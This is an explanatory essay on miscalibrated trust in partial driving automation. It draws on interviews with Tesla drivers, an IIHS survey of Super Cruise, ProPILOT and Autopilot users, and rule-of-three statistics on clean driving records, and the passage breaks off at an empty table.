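# Miscalibrated trust in automated systems: why users feel safe while ignoring the safety rules

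## Trust, feeling safe and safety boundaries

Miscalibrated trust in automation is a mismatch between how much people trust an automated system and what that system can do. People can trust a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, which reduced the benefits. Both examples come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions much later research has adopted. The problem once affected mostly trained operators of aircraft and factory machinery, but it now also affects people who buy cars that can steer themselves.

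Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. One of them, R055, had almost three years of experience with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed on highways but requires the driver to keep hands on the wheel and watch the road. R055 felt safe enough to look away for "a couple minutes", generally on a straight stretch with a long view ahead. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels more than two miles in two minutes. R055 knew the rule and said, "I know you shouldn't do that." Another driver, R033, answered work email on familiar roads, looking down for 15 to 20 seconds at a time, and read presentations and other material on a phone or tablet.

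### Trust, reliance and the feeling of safety

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is the match between that attitude and what the agent can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a questionnaire about trust in technology, and treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. The answer alone can't establish overtrust, because that also depends on how good the system is.

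Trust can also vary in how specific it is, applying to one function or one moment rather than to the whole machine. R055 distinguished fairly well between two Tesla systems, giving "like 200% attention" to FSD Beta, which Tesla was then testing to extend automated driving to city streets, and about 80% of normal attention to Autopilot. This difference doesn't show whether R055's trust in Autopilot was right. R048 was chatting on a road they had driven many times when they looked up and saw a giant block of Styrofoam ahead, which the car ran over.

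Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that leads from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and finally action. Many factors can keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and traced some of the confusion to the 1990s. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration as the relation between a user's reliance on a system and the system's reliability, while Lee and Moray defined it in terms of the user's trust. The difference matters because,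 in Bauhs and Cooke's experiment, information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in it but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Correcting users' trust in a system may therefore do little to change how they use it.

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, as distinct from how likely harm is. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, analysed the same interviews to study this feeling. They treat trust as a judgement about the system and perceived safety as an emotion. In their model, a driver who judges the car capable therefore trusts it, therefore feels safe, and uses it accordingly. Experience of use then feeds back into the judgement. The order of these steps is a hypothesis based on what drivers said, and they call for experiments to test it. The line between judgement and emotion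 is also blurred, since Lee and See count attitudes, including trust, as partly emotional.

The distinction between trust and feeling safe is useful because people's sense of safety often depends on something other than the machine. R011 felt safe because "I can take over at any time", which expresses confidence in their own ability to intervene. R062, an engineer who loved testing such systems, reported feeling safe but claimed not to care if the car drove off a cliff. R002 never feels very safe in any car.

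Feeling safe, trust and reliance differed within one interviewee, R055, who felt completely safe ("I 100 % feel safe") but trusted the system only on a straight road with a long view. R055's reliance varied with the conditions, from looking away for minutes on an open highway to not looking away at all in the city. The gap is wider across the whole group. Some 36% of the interviewees distrusted FSD Beta and none distrusted Autopilot, yet they used FSD Beta slightly more often (4.50 against 4.11 on a five-point frequency scale). Many were testing FSD Beta while gripping the wheel, so they used it often but relied on it very little.

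Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied the other standard vocabulary:

- **Use** is voluntarily switching automation on or off.
- **Misuse** is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions.
- **Disuse** is neglect of automation, commonly after false alarms.
- **Abuse** is something designers and managers do, when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

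Lee and See later described misuse as something people do "inadvertently". That would exclude R055, who misused the automation knowingly. These drivers fit a broader definition, in which misuse is relying on automation where or in ways one should not, whether by mistake or on purpose. Nordhoff and colleagues also ask whether Tesla's requirement to keep hands on the wheel is an example of abuse.

### Partial automation and its limits

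Autopilot and FSD Beta are forms of partial driving automation. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) explains that a Level 2 system controls steering and speed but needs continuous human supervision. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising under set conditions but must take over when the car signals.

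These levels describe how the work of driving is divided between the driver and the car, rather than how well the car drives. An excellent Level 2 system is still Level 2, so a driver cannot work out the level by watching the car perform. Mukherjee and colleagues quote guidance in which the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concedes that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to the average driver.

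The difference matters when something goes wrong. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) describes a Level 3 Mercedes system that lets the driver text or watch videos while Mercedes carries the liability. The site found no sign that Tesla accepted any liability.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, that its engineers designed it for. Autopilot's domain was the highway, but 48 of the 103 interviewees described using it elsewhere. On the product page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla describes FSD Beta's successor as usable on any type of road, a much wider domain. The wider domain does not reduce the driver's duties. Tesla also states on the page that the car is not autonomous and that the driver must supervise actively, and it warns, "Do not become complacent."

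The SAE levels apply only to driving, but the idea of a design domain applies to any machine whose makers publish the conditions it can handle.

### Three forms of boundary

A safety boundary is a published rule about where, when or how people may use a system, or about what they must keep doing while they use it. Boundaries may be set out in writing, given as warnings during use or enforced by the machine. In practice, they differ in how much a person has to do to cross them.

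People can easily break a written rule, even without noticing. In the Model Y manual, Tesla asks drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot on, and texting while driving is illegal in every US state except Montana, according to Fortune (2025). Neither rule physically prevents a driver from picking up a phone.

A warning during use at least interrupts the driver. Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor measures the small turning force of a resting hand, and the car reminds the driver to pay attention when the sensor detects no force. The driver then has to respond, ignore the reminder or trick the sensor.

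An enforced limit is one that the system itself applies by blocking use. For example, drivers can engage Full Self-Driving (Supervised) only below 85 miles an hour. A lockout, which disables the automation for a period after a driver fails to respond to alerts, is also an enforced limit.

One interviewee, R054, had driven under the same rule with and without effective monitoring. R054 had written an entire email at the wheel of a Model X, knowing that its cabin camera was not used to monitor the driver, but could not do so in a Model 3, which did use its camera for monitoring.

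The forms can also contradict one another. In December 2025 a Tesla owner noticed that the newest software no longer displayed a warning about phone use. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the update allowed texting depending on surrounding traffic, as Storyboard18 reported, although the law had not changed. Rules also change over time. In 2022 Tesla emailed FSD Beta users to tell them to keep their hands on the wheel always, but by late 2025, according to Fortune, the paid Full Self-Driving package no longer required it. Driving with hands off the wheel could therefore be a violation in one year and normal use in another, so any count of violations depends on the date and the software version.

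The same three forms exist in other technologies, though some safeguards are hard to classify. For example, some AI agents show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The agent stops until the user answers, but the user can approve with one click. When users click without reading, the prompt works more like a written rule than an enforced limit.

### Four ways of crossing

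People cross safety boundaries deliberately, by accident, or because they misunderstand them or do not know them. Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish knowing violations from misunderstanding and inexperience, but they did not systematically establish which applied to each driver, so classifying them means relying on the drivers' own accounts.

R052 did not know. On first using Autopilot, this driver took it onto ordinary streets without realising that it was meant for highways.

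Misunderstanding a rule is harder to notice, because the person may still be able to recite it. In the interviews, 17% agreed that Autopilot makes driving autonomous. Someone who believes this can take an instruction to stay attentive as legal boilerplate.

R044 deliberately got around the hands-on rule by fixing a heavy tungsten bar to the steering wheel with Velcro so that the sensor would register a hand. R055 also broke the rules knowingly, looking away despite knowing it was wrong. Many other drivers probably did the same, since 90% of interviewees correctly called Autopilot a hands-on feature, but knowing this did not guarantee that they used it properly.

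R071 admitted nodding off with Autopilot engaged, but kept their hands on the wheel, so the car had no sign of it. This was a lapse, but real cases can also involve a deliberate choice. R068 nodded off briefly after 17 or 18 hours of driving with a weight on the wheel, and then decided it was time to take the weight off. Choosing to use the weight had removed the alert that might have caught the lapse.

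The form of the boundary gives a clue about which of these has happened. Users can break a written rule out of ignorance, but attaching a tungsten bar to a steering wheel to fool the system's check for hands on the wheel is deliberate.

### When a crossing shows overtrust

Overtrust is a mistake about the system, so not every safety violation involves it. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) cites a definition from Wagner and co-workers, in which the person underestimates the chance that the machine will fail, the loss if it does, or both. The paper also separates overtrust from complacency, which is too little checking of a system that usually works. Overtrust involves actively assuming that the system can do more than it can.

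By that test, R052's ignorance of the highway rule is not enough, since a person can be unaware of a limit without overestimating the car. Misunderstanding is the clearest case if the driver is mistaken about what the car can do, but a driver who has only misread a rule may still judge the car accurately. Lapses are the weakest evidence because someone can doze off while believing that the car needs watching, although trust may have helped them relax.

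People knowingly break safety rules for different reasons. R055's behaviour shows overtrust if Autopilot is less able to cope with a surprise on a straight road than R055 supposes. R095 used Autopilot in town "all the time" while conceding that it did not work very well there, which is misuse with low trust. R033, the email reader, used to read the whole Wall Street Journal on a phone while driving a Honda Civic, so Autopilot cannot fully explain R033's reading at the wheel. A person can also estimate the risk correctly and accept it, which is reckless, or perhaps a reasonable trade-off, but not a calibration error.

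Better information might help R052 but would do little for R044, who already understands the sensor well enough to defeat it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method measures trust, feelings, behaviour and harm together. Interviews and surveys are the best source for feelings and stated reasons, but they are poor evidence of how common a behaviour is. Nordhoff and colleagues, for example, recruited largely through online Tesla communities, and 91% of their interviewees were men and 30% were engineers. People may also change their answers to make themselves look better.

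Experiments can establish causes because researchers control how often the automation fails, but the sessions are short and the danger is seldom real. Cameras and sensors in ordinary cars record where drivers look over weeks of normal use, but researchers have to guess why. Crash investigators can reconstruct the minutes before a death in great detail. However, they start from crashes, so they cannot tell how many people did the same thing without crashing.

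Workplace and software records are inexpensive to collect in large numbers, but they reveal little about people's motives. For example, a log shows that a user approved an action, but not whether the user read it. Trials of warnings and lockouts measure whether behaviour changes, which matters most for safety. But a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that trust has changed, since a driver may comply with a lockout and still trust the car as much as before.

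## Interviews and surveys: the reasons users give

Drivers who break the rules of partial automation can usually explain why. One driver, R055, defended looking away on a straight highway by calling it a "controlled environment". Such explanations are worth collecting because they contain checkable claims, such as that the car rarely fails or that the driver can step in when it does. The fullest accounts come from three sets of interviews, and a survey of 604 owners gives a rough idea of how common the behaviour is.

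### Three sets of interviews

The 103 interviews with Tesla drivers took place over Zoom between February and June 2022 and lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers recruited drivers online and asked them to suggest others. Each driver worked through a shared questionnaire and answered aloud while the interviewer mostly listened.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker searched the transcripts for factors that drivers connected with trust or feeling safe, and kept the 29 that at least five people had mentioned. Twelve concern the driver (experience, failing eyesight), ten concern the automation (reliability, predictability), and seven concern the surroundings, which here include software updates, published crash statistics and YouTube videos. A program then counted how often words for each factor appeared near words for trust or safety.

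Every factor except release notes came up more often with safety than with trust, and the totals were 3,300 and 1,196. Some of this difference probably reflects the questionnaire rather than psychology, since it had seven questions about feeling safe and four about trust. The word lists are also rough, with "comfortable" counted towards trust and "comfortably" towards safety. Words for experience turned up about equally near words for feeling safe (134 times) and feeling unsafe (133), which Nordhoff and Hagenzieker took to mean that experience may not make people feel much safer. But one of their search terms for experience was "it's Beta", a phrase that drivers would mostly use about the more erratic of the two systems.

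Nordhoff and Hagenzieker put trust before the feeling of safety in their model, partly on the basis of a theory of emotion in which beliefs come before feelings. The drivers' comments don't establish this order. One driver, R037, said that trust and the feeling of safety were both "wrapped up in its predictability", which would make them two effects of one cause. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also acknowledge that drivers may have used the two words interchangeably.

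If drivers feel safe because of what they believe about the car, correcting those beliefs should make them feel less safe. But if a smooth ride directly makes them feel safe, correct information might not change the feeling.

Correct information did not keep these drivers within the rules. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker credit most of them with a correct understanding of the system, and only about ten of the 103 failed to identify Autopilot as a hands-on feature. Nordhoff and colleagues counted 21 people who talked about driving hands-free for longer than the system allows, and 46 who talked about taking their eyes off the road. They did not compare knowledge with behaviour driver by driver, but even if all ten of the uninformed were in both groups, at least 11 hands-free drivers and 36 eyes-off drivers knew that Autopilot required their hands.

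"Correct understanding" is a generous description, since 75% of the interviewees agreed that Autopilot had no safety issues. Most interviewees knew the rule, but many apparently saw little danger for it to prevent.

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone. The group was more ordinary than the Tesla enthusiasts, with 33 women and ages from 19 to 78. Their cars had at least three features from a list that included rear-view cameras, blind-spot warnings and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Some participants had hardly used these features. The study is therefore only partly about partial automation, but it also shows the reasons people give for relying on devices that only give warnings.

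Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 users of Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024, after the system left its Beta phase. Fifteen reported using it at least 90% of the time. The researchers sorted the answers with a framework from the ethicist Florencia Luna, who sees vulnerability as layers that build up from a person's circumstances. The layers here were psychological, operational and social. The researchers argue that the danger comes from their combination, as when a driver trusts the car, faces software that behaves inconsistently, and has had no training.

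### Reasons about the car

The simplest reason users give is that nothing has gone wrong. R084 called Autopilot "super consistent" and described trust "built up over time". R042 had driven 44 miles of freeway without looking up and did not worry about it. The interviews show two problems with relying on a clean record, apart from the statistical question of whether one of that length can support so much confidence.

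One problem with relying on a clean driving record is that it can be due to luck. R006 admitted to being a little too trusting at first, then hit some road debris and realised, "I actually have to pay attention." A driver in an identical car who never met any debris would still have a clean record. The other problem is that software updates change the car. P9, a Full Self-Driving user, said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again". Few drivers seem to do this, even though miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

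Some drivers go further and say the car drives better than they do. P9 said, "I think it's much better than me driving, honestly." P5 had missed a cyclist that the car detected, and P13 noticed the car slowing for pedestrians P13 had not yet seen. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed 99 of the 103 Tesla interviews and quote R084, who said the car braked "faster than I could".

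These observations may well be accurate, but they compare the car with its driver. The rule requires an attentive driver, so the relevant comparison is between a supervised car and an unsupervised one. A car can drive better than its driver on average and still make mistakes the driver would have caught. P10 described intersections where the car had behaved the same way 98 times out of a hundred and then, "out of the blue", did something different.

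The belief was also less common in the larger group. Only 22% of the 2022 interviewees thought FSD Beta was safer than a human, and 63% thought it was not. Some users said the software had improved by 2024, but the 17 people in the later study were also unusually heavy users, so their enthusiasm can't be attributed to better software alone.

A third claim about the car is that it will warn the driver in time, and the Australian interviews contain the clearest examples. One driver was so used to blind-spot indicators that, even in a car without them, they took the lack of a signal to mean the blind spot was clear ("I'm assuming that there's nothing there"). Another no longer saw a need to check anything besides the car for the speed limit. A third said her husband normally drove at 120 kilometres an hour on rural roads with a limit of 100, knowing that the collision alarm and automatic braking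 would activate.

Engineers add a warning as a backup, assuming the driver will keep checking. If the driver stops looking, the warning is the only check left. One of the Australian drivers noticed they had been relying on the sensors when they reversed a son's car, which had none, and stopped millimetres short of a pole. Warnings can also make drivers more careful. Another driver kept further back from the car in front to avoid setting off the alarm.

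This reason depends only on the machine being able to sound an alarm, so it could plausibly apply to any equipment with alarms. However, all three research teams interviewed only drivers.

### Reasons about the driver, the road and the rule

Many drivers feel safe because they believe they can take over in time. One driver, R047, almost always kept a foot on the accelerator so that, if the car braked suddenly, "I can quickly override it." Suryana and colleagues found 26 passages in which drivers talked about braking and feeling safe, and in seven of these the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Drivers can therefore feel safe even when the car performs poorly, and drivers like R047 did so because they expected to correct it.

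That argument is reasonable for R047, whose foot was already in position. It is weaker for R073, who no longer kept a foot near the brake but still expected to have "enough time to engage the brake fully". R012 loved Autopilot largely because it did not require constant readiness, and admitted being "guilty" of not always being prepared to act.

Experience of taking over may also give drivers false confidence. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) found that the same interviewees switched FSD Beta off when they anticipated a failure. They got a lot of practice at taking over, but mostly while holding the wheel and watching the road. They looked away from the road when using Autopilot, which gave them less practice.

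Other drivers, including R055, say they break the rule only where the road is easy. R081 had nodded off on long, empty highways but insisted, "I would never do that when there's cars around." A sleeping driver, however, cannot notice when other cars appear. R092 took out a laptop on a country road with nothing but cows nearby. The road was easy at that point, but the car later entered a small town where the speed limit dropped by 25 miles an hour. R092 did not notice the change and drew the attention of the local police.

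Other users say they need the help. R090 used the system at night when very tired, for fear of falling asleep for a second or two. R027 said it was useful after "a few too many drinks". One of the Australians switched on adaptive cruise control when tired because it would probably react faster than they would, but admitted that they shouldn't have been driving. R086, whose eyesight, hearing and reflexes had declined with age, felt safer in a Tesla than before.

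R086 has a good case if they keep watching the road. Tired and drunk drivers use the system to make up for being unfit to drive, but it needs a fit driver to supervise it. Some assistance may be better than none on a trip they would have made anyway, but it also encourages extra trips. Nordhoff and colleagues counted 44 people who talked about using Autopilot for long-distance travel, and R005 said it had made possible drives that "otherwise would have been impossible".

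The last reason is an objection to the rule itself. R007 called the hands-on requirement "a very clumsy method" of ensuring attention, and would rather share the road with a driver who watches it with their hands off the wheel than with one who rests a hand on the wheel while checking email. R007 is right that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, but that is a reason to monitor drivers' eyes and doesn't justify reading while driving.

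None of the quoted drivers outright dismissed the rules as legal cover for the manufacturer. P8 complained that no company or government would accept liability, but took this as a reason for caution: "You are the only person responsible for your safety."

### Excuses and mistaken beliefs

Some of these reasons resemble excuses that sociologists have long known. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), Gresham Sykes and David Matza asked how young delinquents could break rules that they seemed to accept. They argued that delinquents learn to justify breaking a rule on a particular occasion without rejecting the rule itself. Sykes and Matza described five such justifications, and the drivers' statements match some better than others.

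| Technique | The excuse, roughly | Closest match among the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | I couldn't help it | The tired Australian: "Like most human beings, I do stupid things" |
| Denial of injury | Nobody gets hurt | R055's "controlled environment"; R081's empty highway |
| Denial of the victim | They deserved it | None |
| Condemnation of the condemners | My critics are no better | R007 on the "clumsy" hands-on check, a weak match |
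| Appeal to higher loyalties | I owed it to someone | None that is clear, though R033 did answer the boss's email |

The theory fits best where drivers acknowledge the rule they break, because they have found a way to set it aside without rejecting it. R055 admitted knowing the rule, then immediately cited the "controlled environment". R044, who sometimes sat cross-legged in the driver's seat on long night drives, began with "I know, I shouldn't, but".

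Denial of injury is especially easy for drivers. A driver who reads email during a trip and then says that nobody got hurt is nearly always right about that trip, whereas a vandal who says so is often wrong because somebody has to pay for the damage. The risk on each trip is small and adds up only over many trips, so a driver can honestly report never having seen any harm.

Other reasons are factual beliefs rather than excuses. P9 said that the car drives better, which may be true or false. R044 said that taking both hands off the wheel felt safer because it avoided accidental steering, and someone who believes this has no guilt to neutralize.

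Whether a reason is a belief or an excuse affects what might change the behaviour. Evidence should change a belief but may not change behaviour that rests on an excuse. R006 hit road debris and started paying attention. R068 took the weight off the steering wheel after nodding off, but still described using one as "what I do most of the time". Two drivers can't establish a pattern, and "nothing has gone wrong" may be a sincere inference for one person and a convenient one for another.

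Sykes and Matza also claimed that the justification comes before the act and makes it possible. Interviews held months or years after a habit began cannot test this claim.

### How common the behaviour is

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) is the best source of numbers. It reports a survey of 604 regular users in the United States, conducted between January and November 2021 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The respondents were split almost equally among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Only Super Cruise allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, under certain conditions, but all three systems required the driver to keep supervising.

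IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable letting the car drive itself without watching the road, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Most of these drivers had free-flowing highways in mind, but about half of the comfortable Autopilot users also included major roads with traffic lights. The title goes further than these answers, since the question was about comfort and not about what drivers did.

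Mueller and colleagues asked separately about behaviour. The table shows the share of each group who said they did each thing at least sometimes, first with the system on, then with it off.

| Activity | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |
| Both hands off for more than a few seconds | 44% / 5% | 15% / 8% | 40% / 14% |
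| Reading a book, magazine or newspaper | 3% / 3% | 6% / 4% | 18% / 5% |
| Sleeping | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 10% / 6% |

Super Cruise is designed to allow hands-free driving, so its hands-off figure is no cause for alarm. Texting and looking away are more concerning, and drivers were more than three times as likely to report each of them with Super Cruise on.

The survey also suggests that some of the rule-breaking comes from feeling safe and some from the ordinary habit of using a phone at the wheel. With the system on, 60% of Super Cruise users called texting safe and 49% did it. Among Autopilot users, 44% texted at least sometimes but only 32% called it safe, so at least 12% texted without considering it safe. With the systems off, no more than 3% of any group called texting safe, but between 10% and 18% did it.

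Many drivers also believed that the automation made them better at these other activities. About 56% of Super Cruise users and 46% of Autopilot users said they could text better with the system on. They are probably right, since a driver who isn't steering has more attention to spare for the phone, but that attention should be on the road.

The survey is also relevant to the belief that "I can take over in time". Almost half of Autopilot users (48%), and about a quarter of each of the other groups, had needed to intervene when their car did something unexpected. On the most recent occasion, about three-quarters of the Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users had at least one hand on the wheel, compared with 53% of the Super Cruise users. The sample would not include drivers who failed to take over well enough to be able to answer a survey later.

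### What users think of the safeguards

Most users approved of attention reminders. In each group, 56% or 57% called them extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention, and about half felt extremely safe knowing that the car would alert an inattentive driver. Only about a fifth of those who had received a reminder found it at least somewhat annoying.

Drivers who approved of the reminders did not always obey them. Most of the drivers who had received reminders had been doing something else at the time. Of these, 36% of Autopilot users and 34% of ProPILOT Assist users said the reminders had led them to do it less often, but only 7% of Super Cruise users said so. Another 19% of Autopilot users and 10% of users of each of the other systems said they now did it more. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people may have learned how long they can look away before the alerts escalate, though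 this is a guess. Between 2% and 6% of drivers had done something to stop the reminders so that they could carry on, such as strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel.

Lockouts were less popular with people who had experienced one. Across the whole sample, more than 40% of each group called lockouts extremely helpful, compared with 32% of Autopilot users who had experienced one. Among drivers who had been locked out, 54% in both the Autopilot and Super Cruise groups were at least somewhat annoyed.

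The survey probably overstates how often lockouts occurred. About 44% of Super Cruise users and 39% of Autopilot users reported a lockout, but 20 people had evidently counted ordinary shutdowns, such as those in bad weather. ProPILOT Assist had no lockout, so its users were judging the feature from a description.

The half who felt extremely safe because of the reminders may include two kinds of driver. Some may feel safer because the alerts keep them attentive, as the designers intend. Others may feel safer because they can look away until the car beeps, like the Australians who relied on their blind-spot indicators. The survey question does not distinguish between them, and a safeguard could get a high approval rating for either reason.

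### How far to believe the answers

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, Nordhoff and colleagues, Suryana and colleagues, and Nordhoff and De Winter all analysed the same 103 interviews, so their agreement does not amount to replication. The Australian and Full Self-Driving interviews are independent, and the people interviewed gave some of the same reasons, notably relying on the car when tired and letting attention drift on long drives. But in all three sets one researcher did most of the coding, and Nordhoff and Hagenzieker did not measure whether a second person would have sorted the statements the same way.

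The participants were volunteers, and most liked the technology enough to keep using it. Tesla had given early access to FSD Beta to presidents of owners' clubs and to drivers with high scores on its own safety measure. Mukherjee and colleagues required at least six months of use. Mueller and colleagues contacted 8,464 people, of whom 2,068 refused, and excluded 256 who never or almost never used the automation in their cars. The samples therefore largely miss drivers who tried the automation, were frightened and stopped using it, which probably makes buyers seem more comfortable with it than they are.

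Self-report could make the figures too low or too high. R081 was "a little embarrassed" to tell people about nodding off, and others who nodded off may not have mentioned it. Participants in the Australian interviews attributed some of the worst behaviour to other people, especially husbands, partly because the researchers asked what other drivers did wrong.

In the last row of the survey table, 6 per cent of Autopilot users, about 12 people, said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system off. A few may have meant a momentary nod, but careless or joking answers seem at least as likely. Differences of a few percentage points in the table therefore deserve little weight. The large gaps for texting and looking away are much harder to explain by such answers.

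Drivers may also come up with their reasons afterwards. The interviewers asked them whether they felt safe and why, and a polite person will give a reason when asked. R033 attributed reading at the wheel to being comfortable with Autopilot on familiar roads, but the habit predated the Tesla. The stated reasons are good evidence of what drivers consider an acceptable explanation, but weaker evidence of why they acted as they did.

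The comparison between brands is the weakest part of the survey. The difference between 53% for Super Cruise and 12% for ProPILOT Assist might reflect the cars, the owners or both. ProPILOT Assist keeps working while the driver steers, which may remind drivers that they are still driving. IIHS researchers later asked owners about steering in *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024). The owners also differed in age and sex. Some 61% of Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31% of Autopilot users, and men made up 68% of the Super Cruise group but 52% of the ProPILOT Assist group. The survey method varied too, with 90% of Super Cruise users answering by telephone and two-thirds of Autopilot users answering online. Mueller and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects of the design from those of the drivers, and that they did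 not set out to estimate how common these behaviours are.

Comparing the same drivers with the system on and off avoids most of this, because age and sex stay the same. The rise in texting among Super Cruise users from 14% to 49% is therefore better evidence than any difference between brands. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the automation, because drivers choose when to switch it on. A driver who uses Super Cruise on an empty interstate and turns it off in town might text more on the interstate even without it.

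## Does a trouble-free record justify feeling safe?

The simplest reason drivers gave for looking away from the road was that they had been doing it for months and nothing had happened. A clean record is evidence of safety, but by the standard calculation, one person's mileage provides very little evidence when failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability, p, of a dangerous failure on every mile, and what happens on one mile does not affect any other. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n.

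A driver with n clean miles cannot work out p, but can rule out values so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely. Statisticians usually set "very unlikely" at 5%. The highest value of p that survives this test satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), but 3/n is close enough once n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

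The 95% in "95% upper bound" means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one driver in twenty would have gone this long without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the car is at least this good.

R042's 44 miles of freeway without looking up can therefore rule out only a failure rate worse than about one per 15 miles. The same calculation applies to any repeated action. Someone who has approved 200 permission prompts from an AI agent without harm can rule out only a rate of harmful actions above about 1.5%, or one in 67 prompts.

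### What 10,000 clean miles can show

If a car has a dangerous failure once per 100,000 miles on average, the chance of driving it 10,000 miles without one is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. Out of 1,000 drivers who each cover that distance, about 905 will have no failure and about 95 will have at least one. The 905 can truthfully report that nothing has gone wrong, even though their cars have the same failure rate as everyone else's.

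By the rule of three, each of the 905 can rule out only failure rates above 3 per 10,000 miles, or one per 3,333 miles. That limit is 30 times the true rate. Showing that the rate is below one per 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 miles without a failure, which is 20 years of driving at 15,000 miles a year.

After 10,000 miles without a failure, the driver can be confident that the car doesn't fail as often as once per 1,000 miles, because a car that did would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of such a run. But the chance is 90% for a car that fails once per 100,000 miles and 99% for one that fails once per million. The driver therefore can't tell from this record which of those two cars they have, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

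In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the same equation to calculate how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

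They also calculated that estimating a failure rate to within 20%, rather than just putting a ceiling on it, takes about 96 failures. The 1,000 drivers in the example would cover 10 million miles between them and meet about 100 failures. A manufacturer that collected all of their records could therefore estimate the rate fairly well, but almost every owner would know next to nothing about it from their own driving.

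### Which miles count

The calculation treats miles as independent, but real miles often aren't. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object to this assumption in road-test statistics because some failures are neither random nor independent, and safety depends largely on unusual cases. A commuter who drives the same 20 miles 500 times has covered 10,000 miles, but has mostly learned how the car handles those 20. If the car always misreads a certain kind of junction and the commute has none, the record will stay clean until the commuter takes a route that does.

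Software updates and new roads also weaken the evidence from a trouble-free record, but they don't make it useless. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which an autonomous vehicle moves to a setting with fewer adverse scenarios (9%, down from 14%). With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting alone, confidence in the vehicle was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised it to about 89.9%, where it levelled off, so more miles in the old setting would have added little. The ceiling depended on the calculation's assumptions.

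A driver can also have a trouble-free record even though the car makes mistakes. If the driver watches the road and corrects the car, the record reflects the car and driver together and can't show what the car would have done alone. A driver who looks at a phone may not notice the car drift towards the next lane and come back. That driver can be sure only that there was no crash, which is weaker evidence than a record without failures, because most failures on an empty road do no damage.

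### Multiplying by inattention

An automation failure harms someone mainly when the supervising driver doesn't handle it. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) express the rate of unhandled failures as the automation's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver doesn't handle.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

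| Car and driver | Dangerous failure once per | Driver misses | Unhandled failure once per |
|---|---|---|---|
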